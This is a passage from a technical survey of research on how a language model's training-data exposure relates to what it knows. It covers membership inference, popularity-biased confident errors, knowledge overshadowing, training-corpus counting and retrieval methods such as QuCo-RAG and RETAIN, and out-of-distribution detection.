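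The same number of copies can also leave different traces. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts less well than models trained on 100 billion. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. To infer the number of copies from a trace, a researcher would need to know how much other text the model was trained on and when in training the copies appeared.

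A stronger method corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on different random halves of their data. To judge whether a model had been trained on a text, they compared its loss on that text with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained on the text and some not. AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across models of six sizes, up to 1 billion weights, each trained once on every text in its half. In a separate test on a model with 44 million weights, AUROC rose from 0.62 when the model was trained once on each text to 0.74 when it was trained twice on half as many texts. Texts from late in training also tended to be easier to detect. Few people could afford to use this method on a large commercial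 model, since it involves training many similar models from scratch.

Tests on ordinary public models are harder to interpret. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, the loss test on OLMo 2 1B had an AUROC of 0.60 for sentences from the middle of novels, and did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. For 12 famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUROC was 0.83. But lines copied that often in one corpus are famous in the other too, so it is hard to separate the effect of exposure from whatever else makes a famous line easy to predict. For the same 12 lines, the AUROC rose to 0.94 when the comparison sentences were newly written modern prose instead of slightly altered originals.

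Differences in the test sentences and the amount of training data may explain why these results seem to conflict with the perfect scores Wei and colleagues found at 64 copies. The novel sentences had only 10 to 16 words, and most comparison sentences differed from a real one by a single word, so the model had probably seen almost all of their wording too. OLMo 2 also trained on several trillion tokens, which would dilute the effect of each copy.

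For facts, membership in the training data is not sharply defined. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text absent from the training data may overlap heavily with texts that are present, while a paraphrase can keep the information but none of the original wording. Someone's birthday could appear in ten news stories in the training data even if the exact sentence a researcher tests does not.

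A detectable trace also doesn't mean that the model can recall the text. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' method rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Given the first 50 tokens of even the easiest of them to reproduce, the model would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50.

### Asking the model

Researchers could also ask a model what it has seen a lot of. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) reports a similar test, which asked two OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion weights about entities' popularity rather than their exposure. The researchers compared the answers with the number of times each entity was mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data. In one version, the model rated an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In the other,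 it chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers combined many such choices into a ranking.

For each of five types of entity (people, places, organisations, artworks and products), they counted the mentions of 5,000 random entities and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent. The table gives the average rank correlation with the number of mentions.

| Source of the ranking | All 400 | 200 rarest | 200 most frequent |
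|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, ratings | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, ratings | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The rank correlations in the first column are high largely because the entities were either very rare or very frequent, with none in between. A method that only identified each entity's group, and ordered the entities within each group at random, would still have a rank correlation of 0.75. The models can clearly distinguish very rare entities from very frequent ones, but their rankings within each group are much less accurate.

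Models may also infer popularity from other facts they have learned. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's area and its number of mentions in OLMo 2's training data, both on logarithmic scales. Their models used frequency to estimate size, but a model could equally use a country's size to estimate how often people write about it. A correct popularity rating is therefore weak evidence that the model can access a stored count.

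Among the rarest entities, the models' pairwise choices still matched the counts better than page views did. The match was much closer for products (0.54 for the smaller model and 0.48 for the larger) than for people (0.15 and 0.14). A model's choices would rank obscure people, such as someone who appears in a single obituary, only slightly better than chance.

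## Why confidence follows popularity even when the answer is wrong

A model that cannot recall who directed an obscure film will often name a director anyway, sometimes one better known than the film's actual director. If it gives that name a high probability, its confidence reflects how familiar the name is rather than whether it is right. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make such errors and how confident they are when they do.

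The researchers asked six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and five open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. Every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy on all three subjects. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, named the right performer for 12% of the songs, with an average confidence of 0.79.

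An entity's popularity, measured by the number of languages in which Wikipedia has a page about it, served as a stand-in for training counts. For a pair of entities, the stand-in was the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

### Which wrong answers models give

When models get a birthplace wrong, they tend to name a famous city. Between 69% and 79% of the open models' wrong answers were better known than the right ones. ChatGPT's wrong answers had pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct birthplaces. It also kept naming the same cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

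The evidence is weaker for films and songs, where 44–64% of the open models' wrong answers were better known than the right ones. A name picked at random from the right answers to other questions would also be better known about half the time. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 languages against 21.

Some wrong answers are closely associated with the question rather than famous in general. For example, a model may name a film's producer instead of its director. In the open models, 33–47% of wrong birthplaces appeared in more articles with the player than the right birthplace did. For films and songs, the share was only 5–16%.

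The link with confidence is more consistent. Among wrong answers, Ni and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between confidence and each popularity measure, after removing the influence of the other measures. Models were more confident when more articles mentioned both the question's subject and the wrong answer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. The correlation was close to zero for birthplaces, perhaps because so few articles mention both a player and a city that the counts hardly vary. Larger models did not reduce the problem, as the correlations for films and songs were about the same in the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

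These are only correlations, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models recall many more rare facts, and their remaining errors may follow a different pattern.

### Correcting confidence with counts

Popularity can still help flag wrong answers, even though it can raise a model's confidence in them, because right answers usually have much higher pair counts. The directors that Llama 3 8B named correctly shared a median of 11 articles with their films, compared with zero for the wrong directors it named. The difference remained, on average, when the researchers compared answers given with similar confidence.

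They therefore trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the popularity measures. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, after removing some questions where right or wrong answers were too dominant. The table gives averages over models and subjects. "Agreement" is the share of answers that a yes-or-no verdict based on the score correctly classifies as right or wrong, and a dash marks an unreported figure.

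| Score | Average confidence in wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Confidence after isotonic regression | 0.305 | 0.038 | 0.837 | 77.1% |
| Network using confidence only | – | 0.052 | 0.840 | 77.1% |
| Network using confidence and pair count | 0.265 | 0.050 | 0.877 | 82.6% |
| Network using confidence and all popularity measures | 0.254 | 0.050 | – | 83.7% |
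| Same, but the model estimates the popularity | 0.314 | 0.049 | – | 79.0% |

Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Popularity contributed little to either improvement. A network that used only the model's confidence reached a calibration error of 0.052. Isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts confidence to match observed accuracy without reversing the ranking of any answers, achieved 90% of the drop in confidence on wrong answers.

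Adding popularity to confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling confidence can't do. Adding the pair count raised AUROC, which measures this separation, from 0.840 to 0.877. The gain was similar with the natural mix of right and wrong answers (0.835 to 0.876), but smaller when the researchers trained the network on one subject and tested it on another (0.828 to 0.845).

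The benefit also depends on the subject. For films and songs, the pair count alone agreed with correctness 88% and 87% of the time, compared with 82% and 81% for the model's confidence. For birthplaces, the pair count agreed only 62% of the time, compared with 69% for confidence.

An AUROC of 0.877 is still well below the 0.95 at which abstaining lost few correct answers in Yona and colleagues' simulation. Most of the improvement also depends on outside popularity counts. Agreement rose from 77.1% to 83.7% with Wikipedia figures, but only to 79.0% when the models estimated popularity themselves. This fits Mozafari and colleagues' finding that models rank popularity only coarsely.

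### When a common association hides a rarer one

A model may give a popular wrong answer because it ignores part of the question. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this knowledge overshadowing. In an example from the follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning names Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The words "machine learning" and "famous" outweigh "African", so the model answers as if that word were missing. This would also explain its confidence, because Bengio is a good answer to the question without "African".

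To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on groups of statements that share most of their words but have different answers. In one group, five invented events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. They then measured how often the model answered "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event. The relative hallucination rate, *R*, is this error rate divided by the rate at which the model correctly answered "Dubai" for the Dubai events.

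If *P* is the number of common statements for each rare one, Zhang and colleagues found that

$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} ,$$

where α and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of the imbalance therefore raises *R* by the same amount. They fitted formulas of the same form for the size of the model and for the length of the prompt relative to the words that distinguish the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the relative length is 7, because "singer" is one of seven words. One model answered Kim Jong Un.

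The researchers fitted these formulas to models trained on sequences of random tokens, then used them to predict *R* for models fine-tuned on invented facts written in ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 46% or 54%.

The logarithm fits some of the earlier results better than others. In the 2024 experiments on event locations, Llama 2 7B had rates of 51%, 59%, 68% and 74% at imbalances of 10, 25, 50 and 100 to one. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first and last rates predicts 60% and 67% for the middle two. For GPT-J, the same method predicts 48% and 62%, but the measured rates were 40% and 52%. The law must also fail at large imbalances, because a logarithm keeps growing and a rate cannot exceed 100%. In the tests with random tokens, Llama 2 7B reached 100% at an imbalance of 100 to one.

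The claim that larger models overshadow more is also less certain than it sounds. In those tests, the Pythia models' average rate rose only from 77% at 160 million weights to 82% at 2.8 billion, and barely changed at the sizes in between. The higher rates came from other model families, which differ from Pythia in more than size.

Because of overshadowing, a fact's own frequency may not be enough to locate the boundary of a model's knowledge. A model might correctly recall a fact with 100 mentions if nothing similar competes with it, but get it wrong if a similar fact has 10,000. This is hard to test on ordinary training text because someone would have to identify every competing fact. Zhang and colleagues found examples in OLMo 7B, which gave male names when asked for female AI scientists, but only for a handful of chosen prompts.

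### Subtracting familiarity

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no counts. Their method, CoDA, hides one word of the prompt and compares the model's probabilities with and without it. If hiding the word makes little difference to the likely answers, the model is probably ignoring it. The method then scores each possible next token *y* by

$$\log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt with the word hidden}) .$$

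Suppose Bengio has a probability of 0.30 with the word "African" and 0.33 without it, while an African researcher has 0.10 with it and 0.01 without it. The scores are about −0.1 and 2.3, so the method picks the African researcher.

Hiding single words raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 41.4% to 65.0% on a test built from the researchers' own overshadowing examples, but made almost no difference on TriviaQA (56.0% to 56.3%). Either overshadowing causes few ordinary trivia errors or hiding single words does not fix them.

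Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, use a similar subtraction to measure confidence in a complete statement. They calculate the statement's log probability after a description of factual statements and again after a description of non-factual ones, then take the difference. A common name or phrase should raise both probabilities by about the same factor, so its effect should cancel out. A logistic function then turns the difference into a confidence between 0 and 1.

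Calibration depends on how well the errors in the two log probabilities cancel. If both errors have the same average and standard deviation σ, and a correlation of ρ, and the assumed share of true statements is correct, the calibration error (here a root-mean-square version) is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho} .$$

If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this limit is about a third of what it would be if they were unrelated. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether the effects of word frequency cancel.

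The tests used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The method had the lowest average ECE of the ten compared, at 0.115. Its average AUROC was 0.69, about the same as comparing the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" when it judges a statement. In Hindi the ECE was only 0.06, but the AUROC was 0.58, close to chance. The Hindi scores were well calibrated, but they were nearly as uninformative about which statements were true as the constant 0.6 was about which birthdays were right.

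### Searching trillions of words

When the training text is public, a program can count names and phrases in it instead of estimating their frequency from the model. But reading trillions of tokens for every question would take far too long.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts phrases with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "aabaca", the sorted suffixes are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other, so the number of times "a" appears is the length of its block, which is four. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the two ends of its block by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches. This takes about 40 steps for each end in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens.

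Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever its length. Building the index for 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processors, and the index takes up 7 bytes of storage per token. Liu and colleagues built indexes for four public collections: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

Counts that are fast to compute don't necessarily help predict whether a model's answer is correct. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used an index to count how often short runs of tokens from questions and answers appeared in the RedPajama models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training data. On open trivia questions, counts from the question predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own token probabilities were better predictors than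 any count, and answers that were very frequent in the training data were often wrong.

Combining token probabilities with counts helped a little. On TriviaQA, a small decision tree classified 77.3% of answers correctly from the probabilities alone and 78.1% with counts added. The improvement looked larger on a set of Google queries (58.8% to 72.7%), but a simple cutoff on the probabilities already reached 64.2%, and results varied widely between repetitions.

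The weak results make sense given what the researchers counted. In a question about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848, one of the word sequences counted is "Published on Feb", and its frequency is unrelated to the answer. The pair counts that worked for films and songs do connect the question with the answer.

### Checking claims as the model writes

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use counts of both entities and pairs to decide when a model should look something up. Their system is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It works as follows:

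1. Before the model answers, a small language model extracts the entities in the question. If they appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in the training text, the system searches Wikipedia with the question and adds what it finds to the prompt.
2. After each sentence of the answer, the small model extracts any claims as a subject, a relation and an object. The system counts how often the subject and object appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text. If the count is zero for any claim, it searches for the subject and relation and has the model rewrite the sentence.

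In one test question, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without retrieval, it named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and an earlier method that monitors token probabilities detected no uncertainty about him. QuCo-RAG found that the film's title was rare, retrieved a document and got the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then wrote that his mother was Anna Żuławski. The two names never appeared together, so the system searched again and found the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

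The researchers tested the system on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, two sets of questions that take several facts to answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. Because GPT-5-chat's training data is secret, the system used counts from OLMo 2's training text for that model.

| Model | Questions | No retrieval | Best other retrieval method | QuCo-RAG |
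|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | HotpotQA | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5-chat | 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5-chat | HotpotQA | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

These gains reflect both spotting doubtful claims and finding documents that correct them. QuCo-RAG also searched more often than most of the methods it was compared with. With OLMo 2 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, it made 2.6 searches per question, while the methods that monitor the model's own uncertainty made 1.0 to 1.4. But more searching alone is not enough, since a method that searched after every sentence made five searches per question and scored only 21.1%.

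Removing the check on each sentence lowered the score from 32.7% to 27.6%, and removing the check on the question instead lowered it to 30.2%. Raising the frequency threshold from 1,000 to 10 million left the score between 32.2% and 32.7%, so the system's success is weak evidence that a particular count marks the limit of what a model knows.

Min and colleagues tested detection more directly by taking 200 wrong answers from each question set and having another AI model mark the false sentences. The co-occurrence check caught 52% of these sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the sentences it missed paired two entities that do appear together but gave the wrong relation between them, like naming a film's producer as its director. Searching for the subject, relation and object as one phrase raised detection to 81% and 77% but required 39–51% more searches. All the sampled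 answers were wrong, so the test doesn't show how often the check would flag a true sentence.

Aliases can cause false alarms, since a passage that mentions "NYC" does not count as evidence for a claim about "New York City". Dates can let false claims through. If a model says that Kalai was born on 3 July, a conference page that lists his talk on that date could be enough to pass the check.

### Answering from the training documents

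A system can also read the training documents instead of just counting names in them. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) did this in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* with Pythia 12B, an open model trained on 207 billion tokens from the Pile. They treat a question as answerable, and so within the model's knowledge boundary, if at least one training document contains the answer.

To sort TriviaQA questions this way, they searched for documents that contain both the answer and the main names in the question. They used Llama 3.1 8B to check whether any of the first 100 documents was sufficient. If the search found no suitable document, they tried the ten passages closest to the question in meaning. Llama's labels matched those of human readers 82.8% of the time, while two human readers agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

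The test set has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. Pythia gave its answers almost the same probabilities in both groups, so by this measure, its confidence was almost useless for telling whether it had seen the fact. But the answerable group includes many facts that Pythia had seen and could not recall.

The RETAIN system retrieves the ten training passages closest to the question. A version of Pythia trained for the purpose checks whether each passage contains the answer. If none does, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, a second trained version generates an answer using the first passage that passed the check.

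RETAIN was right in 62.8% of the answers it gave and correctly answered 54.9% of the answerable questions, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 58.6. Methods that train the model to recognise its own ignorance without documents scored at most 40.1. But 95% of the questions are answerable, so F1 depends mostly on correct answers and little on admitting ignorance. A separate, more relevant test used 930 questions that even people cannot answer, and RETAIN declined 87.6% of them.

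Kusuma and colleagues also found that Pythia answered better from its own training documents than from the reference documents supplied with TriviaQA (F1 of 68.3 against 60.6). They suggest that familiar text helps the model recall what it learned. A simpler explanation is that Llama had already classified the training documents as sufficient.

The system can answer a question about someone with a single obituary if it finds the obituary, even if Pythia retained nothing from it. This may serve users better, but what the system can answer then depends less on Pythia's memory than on the collection of documents and the quality of the search.

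### What closed models do not offer

All these methods need a searchable copy of the training text, which developers of closed models do not provide. Another corpus can partly substitute for it, as the GPT-5-chat results show, and Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rare in one large corpus are usually rare in others. But a zero count in a substitute is less reliable, because the developer may have trained on books, licensed archives or private data that the substitute lacks. Substitutes also become outdated, since a corpus collected in 2024 has no evidence about events in 2025.

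Methods that rely on confidence need the model's token probabilities, which are not always available. Min and colleagues could not run one such method on GPT-5-chat because of the limits of its public interface.

Counting costs less than searching by meaning. An index for counting in OLMo 2's 4 trillion training tokens takes up about 28 terabytes and needs no graphics processors. Kusuma and colleagues indexed passages by meaning for a corpus about a twentieth of that size, which took 240 hours on three graphics processors. The same equipment would need more than six months for OLMo 2's corpus. A large developer could afford both kinds of index, and could give its model access to the counts without publishing the text.

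## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also examine a question before answering it, and decline if the question looks too different from the training data. It can do this without a searchable copy of the training text or an answer to check. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

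*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out-of-distribution if its probability density under the distribution that produced the training data is below a small threshold. Nobody knows that density exactly, so a detector gives each input a score that should rank inputs in roughly the same order as their densities. Researchers often set the cutoff so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts.

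Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that preserve the right answer from changes that introduce something new. If a program has learned to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, a cartoon cat is unfamiliar but "cat" is still the correct label, while neither label is correct for an aeroplane.

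### The highest class probability

A classifier such as the cat-and-dog program gives each class a number, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Exponentials exaggerate small differences between logits, so the top probability is often high for no good reason. With two classes, logits of 3 and 0 become probabilities of 95% and 5%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90. For a classifier trained on film reviews, the top probability distinguished film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. Subtler differences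 were harder to detect. For a program trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 for detecting tweets and 0.61 for detecting blog posts.

Li and colleagues object that this score measures doubt about which label to choose rather than whether the input is familiar. The cat-and-dog program may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats. A photograph of several objects can have a low top probability even though it comes from the same source as the training data. Scores of this kind separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

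### The probability of the input

A density model learns how probable whole inputs are, so a low density should be a more direct sign of unfamiliarity. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a density model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. They trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of subjects such as dogs and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They repeated the test with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

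| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The house numbers scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts text token by token, had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to photographs of animals and vehicles.

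For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the average and variance of each set of images and the curvature of the model's log density. Images that vary little and lie near a peak of the density can score higher than the training images.

A biased coin has the same property. If it lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But it almost never occurs, because so many sequences have around ten tails. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would treat 100 heads as the most normal result.

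*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about images. A region can have a high density but so little volume that the model almost never generates an image from it. This would explain why models trained on animals and vehicles don't generate house numbers, even though they assign them high densities. The paper's detector therefore combines an image's density with an estimate of how many directions the data can vary in near that image.

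Another remedy, the typicality test, checks whether an input's log probability is close to the usual value, so it would flag 100 heads. But it would accept any strange input whose probability is ordinary. Other researchers have attributed the detection failures to the simplicity of the unfamiliar images, but *Resultant* (2024) points out that this can't explain failures when the familiar and unfamiliar images are similarly complex, and describes the underlying cause as unresolved.

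Even a perfect density model would not settle which inputs are abnormal, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue. Density depends on how we describe the data. If *f* is a reversible change of description, the new density is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|} .$$

Some square plots of land have sides that are equally likely to be any length up to 10 metres. Measured by side, every plot has a density of 0.1. Measuring by area, *f*(*x*) = *x*², divides that density by *f*′(*x*) = 2*x*, so a plot with a 1-metre side has a density of 0.05 and one with a 9-metre side has about 0.006. The larger plot then looks nine times as unusual, though the land is the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable description can give every point the same density or rank the points in any order. Typicality tests also depend on the description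 chosen.

Their argument is about continuous data, so it doesn't apply to the probability of a sentence. Text consists of separate tokens, and renaming them leaves that probability unchanged. But the argument does apply to methods that fit a density to a language model's hidden states, because those densities depend on how the network represents the text.

### Ratios and distances

Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones come from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model of the familiar numbers gives −3 and 3 the same score, although −3 is almost certainly familiar. Comparing the two densities solves this:

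$$\log \frac{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)} = 2 - 2x .$$

The ratio is high for −3 and low for 3, but calculating it requires knowing the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. If their mean were −2 instead, the same formula would rate them as more familiar than the familiar inputs.

In practice, researchers use a broad background model as a stand-in for the unfamiliar source. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that dividing by the background model's likelihood improves detection. The division can cancel the effect of features that make an input probable under both models, as Srey and colleagues' subtraction was meant to do for common words.

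A different approach measures how far an input's hidden state is from those of the training examples. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu) ,$$

where *z* is the hidden state, μ is the average over the training examples and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. In one dimension, if the training values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and has a distance of 9. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad background collection.

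Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance can only work if their hidden states differ from those of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so their hidden states overlapped, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In other tests, measuring distance only along the directions most useful for detection raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

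Random network distillation uses prediction error instead of distance. A developer takes an untrained network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on the training data. A large error on a new input suggests that the second network was not trained on anything similar. The random network always gives the same output for the same input, so the error does not come from noisy labels. Like pseudo-counts, the method became known as a way to reward game-playing programs for exploring. However, the second network may also match the first on inputs it was not trained on, so a small error doesn't prove that an input is familiar.

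### Limits on any detector

The example with means of 2 and −2 shows why it is hard to learn a detector from familiar data alone. A rule that works well against one unfamiliar source can fail against another, and the learner can't tell from the training data which source to expect. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) analysed when a learner with enough data can get close to the best possible detector. They found a necessary condition for this and used it to prove that in several settings no learner can do it. They note that the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

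*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. The theory therefore rules out a general guarantee, but useful detectors for particular situations are still possible.

More data and larger models help detect unfamiliar inputs less than one might expect. Some methods measure uncertainty about a model's weights, for example by comparing several separately trained networks. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks with more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one of their experiments, detection got worse with more data. Training a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar images improved detection on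 most tests, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

### Detection for text generators

Ren and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs with PEGASUS, a model they trained to summarise BBC news articles. They scored its summaries by relative Mahalanobis distance and by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A summary has high perplexity when the model assigns its tokens low probability. The table gives each score's AUROC for distinguishing other kinds of text from BBC articles.

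| Text to summarise | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, because the model tended to be more confident on those than on the BBC articles. A common failure of the model on CNN articles was to give "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

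Hofmann and colleagues found that averaging the hidden states of all tokens, as Ren's group did, can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text then have the same average, (0, 0). Their method, AP-OOD, learns to give some tokens more weight than others. On a similar summarisation test, its average AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance on the same hidden states. AP-OOD accepted only 4.7% of unfamiliar texts when the cutoff was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

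Unfamiliar texts were much harder to detect in English-to-French translation. AP-OOD's best average AUROC was 0.774, against 0.723 for perplexity, and it missed 70% of the unfamiliar texts. The results also depend on details of the setup. Using the plain Mahalanobis distance on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, Ren's group reports an AUROC of 0.944, while Hofmann's group reports 0.627.

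Detecting an unfamiliar text is also different from predicting a bad answer. People's ratings of the BBC summaries had a rank correlation of only 0.053 with the relative distance, compared with 0.256 for perplexity, so the distance barely predicted summary quality when the input was familiar. Across familiar and unfamiliar texts together, the distance correlated with ratings better than perplexity did (0.385 to 0.300), and a combination of the scores reached 0.422.

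In translation, none of the methods that Ren's group tested could distinguish legal texts from the training data, with AUROCs of at most 0.51. The model still translated these texts well, so flagging them would have withheld good translations.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a large model

For the summariser, familiar inputs are clearly defined as BBC articles. A chatbot is trained on a large part of the web, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that this blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar. Hofmann's group adds that developers keep training data secret and train models in several stages, so it is unclear which data should define "familiar".

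Some researchers avoid this by using a smaller dataset as the familiar data. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, as familiar and questions about law and medicine as unfamiliar. This can show whether a model distinguishes the two sets of questions, but a model trained on web text has almost certainly read about law and medicine too.

A related mistake can distort scores even with smaller models. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that if researchers label a class as unfamiliar after training on it, the detector's estimate of what familiar data looks like already includes that class. With a large language model, this mistake is hard to rule out for any topic.

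Hofmann and colleagues also report that AP-OOD works on a version of Pythia with 160 million weights. This test is possible because Pythia's training data is public, but this version is tiny by current standards.

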